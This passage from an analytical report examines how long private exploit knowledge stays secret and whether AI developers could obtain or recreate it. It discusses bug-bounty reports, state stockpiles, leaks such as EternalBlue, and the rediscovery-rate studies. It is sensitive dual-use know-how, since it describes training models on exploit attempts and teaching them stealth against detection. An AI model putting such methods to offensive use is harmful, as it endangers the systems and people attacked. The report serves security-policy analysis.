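Researchers wanted to know where that intelligence came from. In February, the Russian security magazine Xakep quoted several of them in *ИБ-специалисты заподозрили, что HackerOne использует их отчеты для обучения ИИ* (2026). YShahinzadeh, a former HackerOne researcher, hoped the company had not trained its agents on researchers' reports. AegisTrail warned that when well-meaning hackers feel the legal system works against them, anger and the need to survive may push them towards crime.

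Sprague denied the accusation on LinkedIn. She said that HackerOne does not train or fine-tune generative AI models on researchers' reports or customers' confidential data, and that it forbids its suppliers to train on the data or keep it. She described Hai, the company's AI system, as a way to speed up checks, repairs and payments.

HackerOne's rivals also stated their positions. Intigriti's founder, Stijn Jans, assured researchers that their work belonged to them. Bugcrowd's terms already barred third parties from training AI on researchers' or customers' data. Both companies also hold researchers responsible for the AI tools they use, according to SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns*. HackerOne promised to update its terms, which Xakep took to mean that the company would put its denial in writing.

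In *Responsible AI at HackerOne*, Singh and Prins (2026), two of the company's managers, commit it not to "train, fine-tune, or otherwise improve" generative models with confidential researcher or customer data. This commitment is mostly outside the company's contract with researchers. The researcher terms that took effect on 11 May (HackerOne, 2026) give the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use researchers' data for its business purposes, including developing products. Their section on AI only refers readers to the company's documentation.

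That documentation includes HackerOne's *Hai Security & Trust*, which repeats the denial but allows for a later change in policy. HackerOne does not "currently" train language models on confidential customer data, and would do so only "with customer permission". The answer doesn't mention asking researchers. The page also says that the company has used other kinds of machine learning for years to classify vulnerabilities, and a promise about generative AI doesn't cover those.

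Hai also uses reports at run time. When a customer asks how a similar flaw was handled before, Hai searches the old reports the customer is allowed to see and gives them to a language model as context. HackerOne says the model keeps nothing afterwards. According to The CyberSec Guru, the company also states in its documentation that agents attacking a system cannot see reports from the platform unless a user supplies one.

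The launch announcement and the denial can both be true if the "exploit intelligence" consists of testing procedures that HackerOne's experts wrote from experience. The CyberSec Guru reads the documentation this way, but outsiders can't check whether that is right, and "trained" was a strange word for it. At its March 2026 rate, HackerOne would receive more than half a million reports a year. Its policy, more than its contract with researchers, keeps those reports out of training data.

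### Bug trackers and penetration testers' records

Software vendors record unpatched flaws in private bug trackers, but a lot of this material is only temporarily private. Google normally opens Chrome's security entries to the public about 14 weeks after a fix, while Apple and Microsoft keep their internal trackers closed. Linux distributors prepare patches together on a mailing list that limits embargoes to 14 days.

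A tracker entry often contains the input that triggers the flaw and a discussion among engineers about whether an attacker could exploit it. These discussions could teach a model which crashes matter, which CVE records rarely explain. The trackers are also growing fast. Sims reports that Chrome's last two versions fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than the previous 23 releases combined.

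Penetration testers write a confidential report for each client, but the flaws it describes are often common types. In 2025 the testing company Synack most often found cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people visit. Flaws in permissions came second, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Thousands of examples of both are public, and testing companies have published hundreds of sample reports.

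The testers' logs can show each command an expert typed, the result, the dead ends and the point at which the expert changed plans. The public record almost never includes such a trajectory of an attack on a real network. Nobody has published an estimate of how many logs survive, and clients have good reasons to want them deleted.

### Closed code, firmware and industrial systems

Much of the world's software has never had public source code. This matters less than it used to for programs that people install, because a model can work from the compiled version, as Mythos Preview did with Windows. Many manufacturers also post updates to firmware, the software built into devices, on their websites, so anyone can download and study them unless they are encrypted.

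Online services are harder to study because outsiders can't obtain even the compiled program. Their flaws are also less likely to enter the archives. Google's researchers noted that cloud providers often fix flaws that AI found without requesting a CVE number. Some companies now give AI systems access to their source code. HackerOne, for instance, lets clients connect their code for its testing agents to use.

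Public attack data on industrial systems is scarce for physical reasons. To damage a chemical plant, an attacker needs access to the right controller and must also know what it does in that plant. The same command to open a valve could be harmless or catastrophic, depending on the pipe. Engineers and plant operators hold this knowledge in drawings, manuals and memory. Such records would help a model attack that plant, or one built the same way, but would hardly improve its general hacking skill.

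### What AI developers hold

AI developers now hold large numbers of vulnerabilities too. Anthropic has a backlog of reported but unpatched flaws and a second backlog of candidates it has not reported. The second contains nearly 18,000 if all of Anthropic's reports up to November came from the 23,019 candidates it had listed by May. Some of the unreported candidates are false alarms or duplicates. Others may be waiting because Anthropic agrees on a workable rate with a project before sending it a large batch.

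By May, 6 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported had patches. *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), a security vendor's commentary on Federal News Network, made the misleading claim that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws that Mythos found. The claim may come from dividing the 97 patches known in May by all 23,019 candidates, which gives 0.4 percent. The vendor's team said it had found 12 more zero-days in the same programs, so Anthropic is not the only company holding such flaws.

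These findings are about as useful for training as other descriptions of flaws, but the records of how models found them are more useful. The public archives contain almost no failed attempts, and a developer can now generate thousands of them. ExploitGym alone produced 741 trajectories in which Mythos Preview failed to exploit the intended flaw.

Developers also hold training environments. Xiaomi built its security tasks from a public archive, so another company with enough engineers could do the same. Realistic copies of a corporate network or a current phone take much more work. The press reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion within a year on training environments of all kinds, which suggests good ones are expensive even for a leading laboratory. Developers rarely say how many of their environments involve hacking.

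### Expert records and full chains

Testers' logs and full exploit chains come closest to passing both tests. No one has published an experiment that trains a model on either, so the evidence for their value is indirect.

The closest comparison for expert logs is practice on contest puzzles, which helped small open models but did little for OpenAI's more experienced one. Logs of real attacks might still add something because they include decisions that are hard to grade automatically, such as how to avoid alerting a company's security staff or whether a target is worth the risk. Developers can replace expert logs with practice where automatic checking works, so the logs should matter most for stealth, judgement and business logic flaws.

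Full chains are scarce, but some of the knowledge in them is already public. Google pays researchers for Linux kernel exploits through its kernelCTF contest and publishes the winning code with explanations. Security companies have published detailed analyses of several phone chains they caught. These analyses rarely cover how developers adapt a chain to dozens of devices and keep it working through updates.

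Tests of Mythos Preview suggest that unpublished knowledge still matters. The model lost most of its ExploitGym successes once Wang and colleagues switched on the standard defences, and private chains contain working methods for getting past those defences. The model did make one V8 exploit work almost every time, although the public versions were unreliable. Reliability can be measured by running an exploit repeatedly, so a model can improve it through practice. Methods for getting past defences are probably the part of a private chain that would be hardest for a model to replace.

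### Whether research is moving into private channels

More of this knowledge may become private. In his article for IBM, Patrick Fussell predicts that experts will gradually move their most advanced work into invite-only chat groups and other small circles, where nobody can collect it to train the next model. He compares this to how some medical and financial communities already operate. He also points to conference speakers who describe a technique without releasing the code, and to tools shared only with known operators. In his view, attack methods would then stay effective for longer, but newcomers would find it harder to learn, and defenders who rely on public research would have to pay for private partnerships.

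Fussell gives no numbers, and the available counts mostly show that publication is increasing. Google counted 5,045 new CVE records in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. VulnCheck's intake of public exploits is about 40 percent above last year's. Project Zero and Anthropic have both decided to publish sooner.

But private reporting is growing faster. HackerOne's submissions rose 130 percent, about three times as fast as VulnCheck's intake. Much of the increase on both sides is junk, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the private share of new vulnerability knowledge can rise while the public archives keep growing.

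Public bug bounty programmes are also closing or pausing. The maintainers of curl ended their bounty in January, HackerOne paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty in March, and the database company Turso retired its programme in May. curl and Turso blamed floods of worthless AI-written reports, while HackerOne said it needed to rethink its incentives. Shubham Shah of Searchlight Cyber told IT Brew that skilled hackers may lose the motivation to use these platforms if the problem continues. They could then publish, sell or keep their findings, and only publication would add to the archives.

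Fussell's prediction is about a small amount of very good work, and none of these counts separates that work from the rest. The signs he cites may also have little to do with AI, since researchers withhold exploit code for other reasons. The Saflok team, for example, kept its proof of concept private in 2024, presumably because most of the hotel locks were still unfixed. A direct test would be to measure what share of talks at the main hacking conferences came with working code in each of the past ten years. A sharp fall after 2023, for the same kinds of target, would support his prediction.

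## How long unpublished exploit knowledge stays private

Experts who move their work into private channels, as Fussell expects, can't be sure it will stay private. Someone else may find the same flaw, or a colleague may sell it. A model may also learn the same skill through practice, without access to the secret. Of these possibilities, researchers have measured only how often people find the same flaw, and the main studies date from 2017, before language models could find flaws.

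### Two counts from 2017

The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, gained rare access to one group's private exploit collection. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed more than 200 exploits the group had gathered between 2002 and 2016, recording when it found each flaw and when, if ever, an outsider made it public.

More than half of the flaws Ablon and Bogart studied were still secret when the study ended, so averaging the lifetimes of the others would have given much too low a figure. They instead used survival analysis, a method from medicine that counts a flaw still secret after eight years as having lasted at least eight. The median lifetime of the 127 flaws with usable dates was 5.07 years. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. To estimate the average, Ablon and Bogart had to project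 beyond their data. They assumed that outsiders find flaws at a constant rate and got 6.9 years, with a plausible range of 5.4 to 8.8.

These lifetimes did not differ significantly by type of flaw, operating system or availability of source code. With only 127 cases, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

Ablon and Bogart also calculated that if the group had cleared out its exposed exploits once a year, it would have discarded 5.76 percent of the collection in the median year. With a clear-out every 90 days, the median was 0.87 percent per 90-day period. Over the whole 14 years, the figure was about 40 percent.

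Herr, Schneier and Morris (*Taking Stock*, 2017) instead counted how often two parties reported the same flaw to its vendor. They collected 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a different person or organisation reported it before the patch became public. Of the 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7 percent) were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14.0 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the second reports came within a month of the first.

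Herr and colleagues think RAND's rediscovery rate is too low, especially over 90 days. Within 90 days, 9.5 percent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of the Android flaws in their data had a second finder. Much of the disagreement comes from whom each study compared. RAND compared one private group with everyone who publishes, while Herr and colleagues compared people who report flaws with one another. Those people often search the same popular products for the same rewards, sometimes with the same tools.

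Neither study measured how often two parties secretly know of the same flaw, which is the main concern of critics of government stockpiles. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made this criticism of the RAND study at the time.

Both counts also contain errors that are hard to measure. Once a patch is out, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues miss later finders. They also miss some earlier ones. For example, two teams found Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. But some bounty hunters report one flaw under several names, which makes one finder look like several.

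The first version of their paper counted duplicates that Google's own automated testing produced. Removing these and adding newly opened records lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three points. In the first version, Herr and colleagues also estimated that rediscovery of flaws the US government keeps secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped that claim from the revision because nobody outside government knows what those flaws are like.

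RAND's data came from one group and remain private, so nobody can repeat the analysis. Logan Brown of Exodus Intelligence, which sells zero-days, told Motherboard that the ones he had seen lasted closer to one year on average, and three at most (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). RAND's data give him a little support, because flaws the group had bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average, though the group seems to have bought only about five.

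### A worked example

Suppose outsiders rediscover a share r of a private collection each year. The share still private after t years is then:

(1 − r)^t

At RAND's rate of 5.76 percent a year, 74 percent of a collection would still be private after five years (0.9424^5). But Ablon and Bogart's own survival curve falls to 50 percent after about five years. For half of a collection to become public in 5.07 years, the annual rate r has to be about 12.8 percent.

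The two figures probably differ because the yearly figure is the median of 14 uneven years and its base appears to include exploits for abandoned products, which Ablon and Bogart left out of the survival analysis. The 12.8 percent figure almost matches the rate Herr and colleagues found, but this is a coincidence, since they measured something else.

| Years | Still private at RAND's yearly rate (5.76%) | At the rate RAND's median lifetime implies (12.8%) | At a hypothetical rate of 50% |
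|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 87% | 50% |
| 2 | 89% | 76% | 25% |
| 3 | 84% | 66% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 74% | 50% | 3% |
| 10 | 55% | 25% | 0.1% |

A government holding 20 flaws would have about 15 left after five years at the first rate, 10 at the second and probably none at the third. Nobody has measured a 50 percent rate for a private collection, but it isn't far-fetched, because the one-year average life Brown claims would mean losing about 63 percent a year.

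Full exploit chains stay private for less time than single flaws because every flaw in the chain has to stay secret. If a phone attack uses three flaws and outsiders find each one independently, the share of such attacks with all three still secret after t years is (1 − r)^(3t), where r is the yearly chance that outsiders find a given flaw. After one year, that share is 84 percent at RAND's rate and 12.5 percent at the hypothetical one.

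The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. But outsiders find the easy ones first, so the remaining flaws should last longer than the table indicates.

The formula also counts flaws, but a model learns mostly from methods. When an outsider finds a flaw and the vendor patches it, the original holder's exploit can remain unpublished for decades, along with any techniques it uses to get past defences. Exploit knowledge can therefore stay out of training data much longer than the flaw stays secret. It can also stop being private sooner if another person or model works out the same method, as Mythos Preview did with the V8 plan that Lee had discussed in private. Neither of the 2017 studies covers methods.

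### Whether AI has raised the rate

Nobody appears to have repeated either count on records from 2026, so the only evidence that AI has raised the rate is two anecdotes and a company statement without figures.

In the most quoted anecdote, Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw in April 2026 that let anyone buy goods from an online store for zero dollars. The vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Someone who sorted the reports told him that once one person finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrive within days. In *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead*, which announced a talk about the case, Anand blamed language models for letting ten people find the same bug "completely by accident".

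The eleven reports all describe one flaw, and the account doesn't include how many other flaws in the same store attracted a single report, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. One flaw in the data that Herr and colleagues collected already had 11 duplicate reports by 2017. Anand's case is more interesting for the kind of flaw. A checkout that accepts a price of zero looks like a business logic flaw, a category that HackerOne considers hard for AI. If AI tools did find it, they can now find at least the simpler flaws in that category.

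In the second anecdote, reported by Help Net Security, the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find one serious flaw in PHP, and Wiz, another security company, independently found the same flaw and a second one. The overlap is a single flaw, and two teams can find the same important flaw almost simultaneously without language models, as happened with Heartbleed.

Anthropic's evidence could be much better because the company handles thousands of findings. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic cited a rise in rediscovery when it shortened its disclosure deadlines, but the company gave no figure for that rise.

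Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the company's totals fell in November because many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its own other findings. Repeated searches by similar models evidently find the same flaws, so other people who use those models will probably find them too. Still, one company finding a flaw twice isn't rediscovery as Herr and colleagues used the term.

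Anthropic could measure rediscovery instead of relying on its impression. Its public ledger has 7,349 dated entries, and the company labels findings that were already known or that someone else had reported. If it published the share of entries that another party reported independently, and how many days later, outsiders would have the first rediscovery rate for flaws that AI found.

If outsiders search twice as hard, a flaw has to survive two years' worth of searching in one year, so RAND's annual rediscovery rate of 5.76 percent would rise to 11.2 percent (1 − 0.9424²). By the same rough calculation, reaching 50 percent would take nearly 12 times as much effective searching as in RAND's period. HackerOne's submissions rose 130 percent in a year, but many were junk, and nobody knows how much people search without reporting anything. A twelvefold rise in searching since 2016 is plausible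 for popular open-source programs but much less so for a power-station controller.

### Secrets that were stolen, sold or leaked

Unpublished exploits can be leaked as well as rediscovered. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the NSA, though nobody has publicly established how it obtained them. In April 2017 it released several Windows exploits, including EternalBlue, which could take over a computer through a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had patched the flaw a month earlier, reportedly after the NSA warned it. According to the *Washington Post*, the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years.

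Many organisations still hadn't installed the patch when the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. British hospitals had to turn patients away. In June, NotPetya, a destructive attack aimed at Ukraine, also used EternalBlue and caused damage that the White House later put at about $10 billion. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, took the two attacks as a reminder that criminals can use the same flaws that governments keep for spying.

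The public toolkit Metasploit had a module for EternalBlue in May 2017, about a month after the exploit stopped being a state secret. Developers have since had years to train models on the module and the many analyses of the exploit.

The leak also gives some evidence of the NSA's rediscovery rate. According to Herr and colleagues, attackers had already used one of the five serious flaws in the leak, and the vendor had patched it. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this 20 percent rate because nobody knows how the leaked flaws compare with the rest of the NSA's stock.

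An agency can also expose an exploit by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese-linked group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group had probably observed an attack and reconstructed the tools from it.

Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, builds exploits for the United States and its close allies. Its former general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets. Over about three years he took at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker, which promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million and said that Williams had overseen its internal inquiry into a leak. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to just over seven years in prison.

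The following month Google described Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that had reached Russian spies and then Chinese criminals. Former employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of it, but nobody has shown publicly that it leaked through Williams.

For AI training, the Trenchant case differs from the Shadow Brokers leak because Williams sold the exploits to a private buyer. The sale gave more attackers access but didn't put the exploits where a developer's web crawler could collect them. Stolen exploits usually become available to models only after someone publishes them or catches them in use.

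Embargoes keep flaws private for days or weeks, but two failed in 2026. In late April, a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2017 and that an AI scan had found in about an hour. About a week later, according to The Decoder, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributions on another kernel flaw, Dirty Frag, but other people who had found the same kind of flaw published it within hours. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

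The Decoder describes the other finders as independent. They may have been, but Copy Fail could also have led them all to look in the same place. Herr and colleagues had the same difficulty judging independence in 2017, because researchers follow one another's work and a public flaw often draws several people to the same part of a program. Either way, a shorter embargo would hardly have helped with Dirty Frag, since five days was already short.

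The other failure was PHP2Shell, probably one of the PHP flaws described above. Word of the flaw leaked before the patch was released. One security company confirmed the leak but withheld the details, and an independent researcher then published a proof of concept while users still had no fix. Akamai gives estimates of between two million and more than five million exposed servers, and blames a race for publicity among people with early access. Akamai competes with some of those people, but the sequence of events supports its complaint. Embargoes are not legally binding and depend on voluntary restraint.

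### Recreating the knowledge through practice

A developer without access to private exploits can have a model produce its own in a training environment, as the CTF-Dojo team did with contest challenges and Xiaomi did with crashes from a public archive. To get full exploits, the developer can use open-source programs with known flaws and automatically check whether the model has retrieved a secret string that only someone in control of the machine could read. The developer then trains the next model on the saved attempts.

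This method requires no human exploit, and it is useful even when most attempts fail. With 49 failures for every success, 10,000 attempts would yield 200 successes and 9,800 recorded failures.

The group RAND studied gathered its 200 or so exploits over 14 years and took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Mythos Preview's complete Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each, so 200 of them would cost about $400,000. At its success rate of eight in 21, the developer would need about 525 suitable flaws, and finding that many is probably the harder part. A model could still learn from these exploits, though they would be useless to a spy agency because they attack flaws that Microsoft has already patched.

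This method is weakest on the later part of an attack. Zhuo and colleagues noted in February 2026 that benchmarks did not yet cover exploit chaining or command and control (how an attacker directs computers already taken over). They want defenders to fill the gap by training offensive agents in audited practice networks, then passing on what those agents learn to models that only defend. If developers do this, they will create a large new stock of expert records that someone will have to guard.

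### What is hard to practise on

Practice works best on software that a developer can copy, break and restart thousands of times.

Closed systems differ in how freely outsiders can practise attacking them. Anyone can install Windows and attack it, even without the source code. Phones are harder to practise on because the maker restricts what outsiders can run and observe on them. An outsider who practises on an online service without permission is usually committing a crime, although the operator could give a model a private copy.

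Training on rare hardware is slow. If a team has one industrial controller and each attempt takes ten minutes including the reset, 10,000 attempts would take about 69 days of continuous running, assuming the device survived. A simulator removes the wait, but building one requires knowing the device well, and a model may learn to exploit mistakes in the simulator that the real controller doesn't have.

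Live networks with human defenders are the hardest to copy. A successful intruder may need to stay unnoticed for months, which no quick automatic check can confirm. A developer can install commercial detection products in a practice network and penalise the model for every alert, which would probably teach some stealth but would not reproduce an employee who becomes suspicious and changes the passwords. The RAND data include an exploit that worked in the laboratory but kept failing in the field, and its developers needed at least two years to make it reliable.

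### Each holding against the four tests

The table applies the four tests for withholding data to the holdings described in the previous section.

The judgements about how well holders guard unpublished exploit knowledge are the least certain. Even where no loss is known, one may have gone unnoticed or unreported, and any collection becomes harder to protect as more people use it.

AI developers' unpatched findings are the easiest to judge, because other people can find the same flaws in public code. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had 37,966 candidate flaws, about 15,000 more than in May.

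| Holding | Does a model need it? | Is it scarce? | Can its holders guard it? | Is it hard to recreate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State stockpiles | Yes, for the later stages | Yes | Often for years, but theft and use both expose exploits | Yes for full chains, less so for single exploits |
| Flaws that companies must report to governments | Very little | Only until the patch | Doubtful, with many recipients | No |
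| Exploits held by brokers and spyware makers | Yes, especially phone chains | Yes | Poorly, since they sell copies and employees can too | Yes for phone chains, less so for single Mac exploits |
| Private bug-bounty reports | Some, for business logic | No | Partly, since the finders know the contents | Mostly no |
| Vendors' bug trackers | Some | Partly | Yes, until the vendor opens them | Mostly no for open software |
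| Penetration-test reports | Little | No | Mostly | No |
| Penetration testers' logs | Probably a lot | Yes | Yes, especially if clients have them deleted | Yes for stealth and judgement, no for routine steps |
| Closed source code and firmware | Some | Source code yes, compiled programs mostly no | Source code mostly, compiled programs no | Yes for online services, though models can often work without the source |
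| Knowledge of industrial systems | Yes, for those systems | Yes | Fairly well, since it is scattered among plants | Yes |
| AI developers' unpatched findings | Very little | Less each month | For weeks or months | No |
| AI developers' trajectories and training environments | Yes | Yes, outside a few companies | Partly, since competitors can learn from a model's outputs | No for open software, yes for realistic defended networks |
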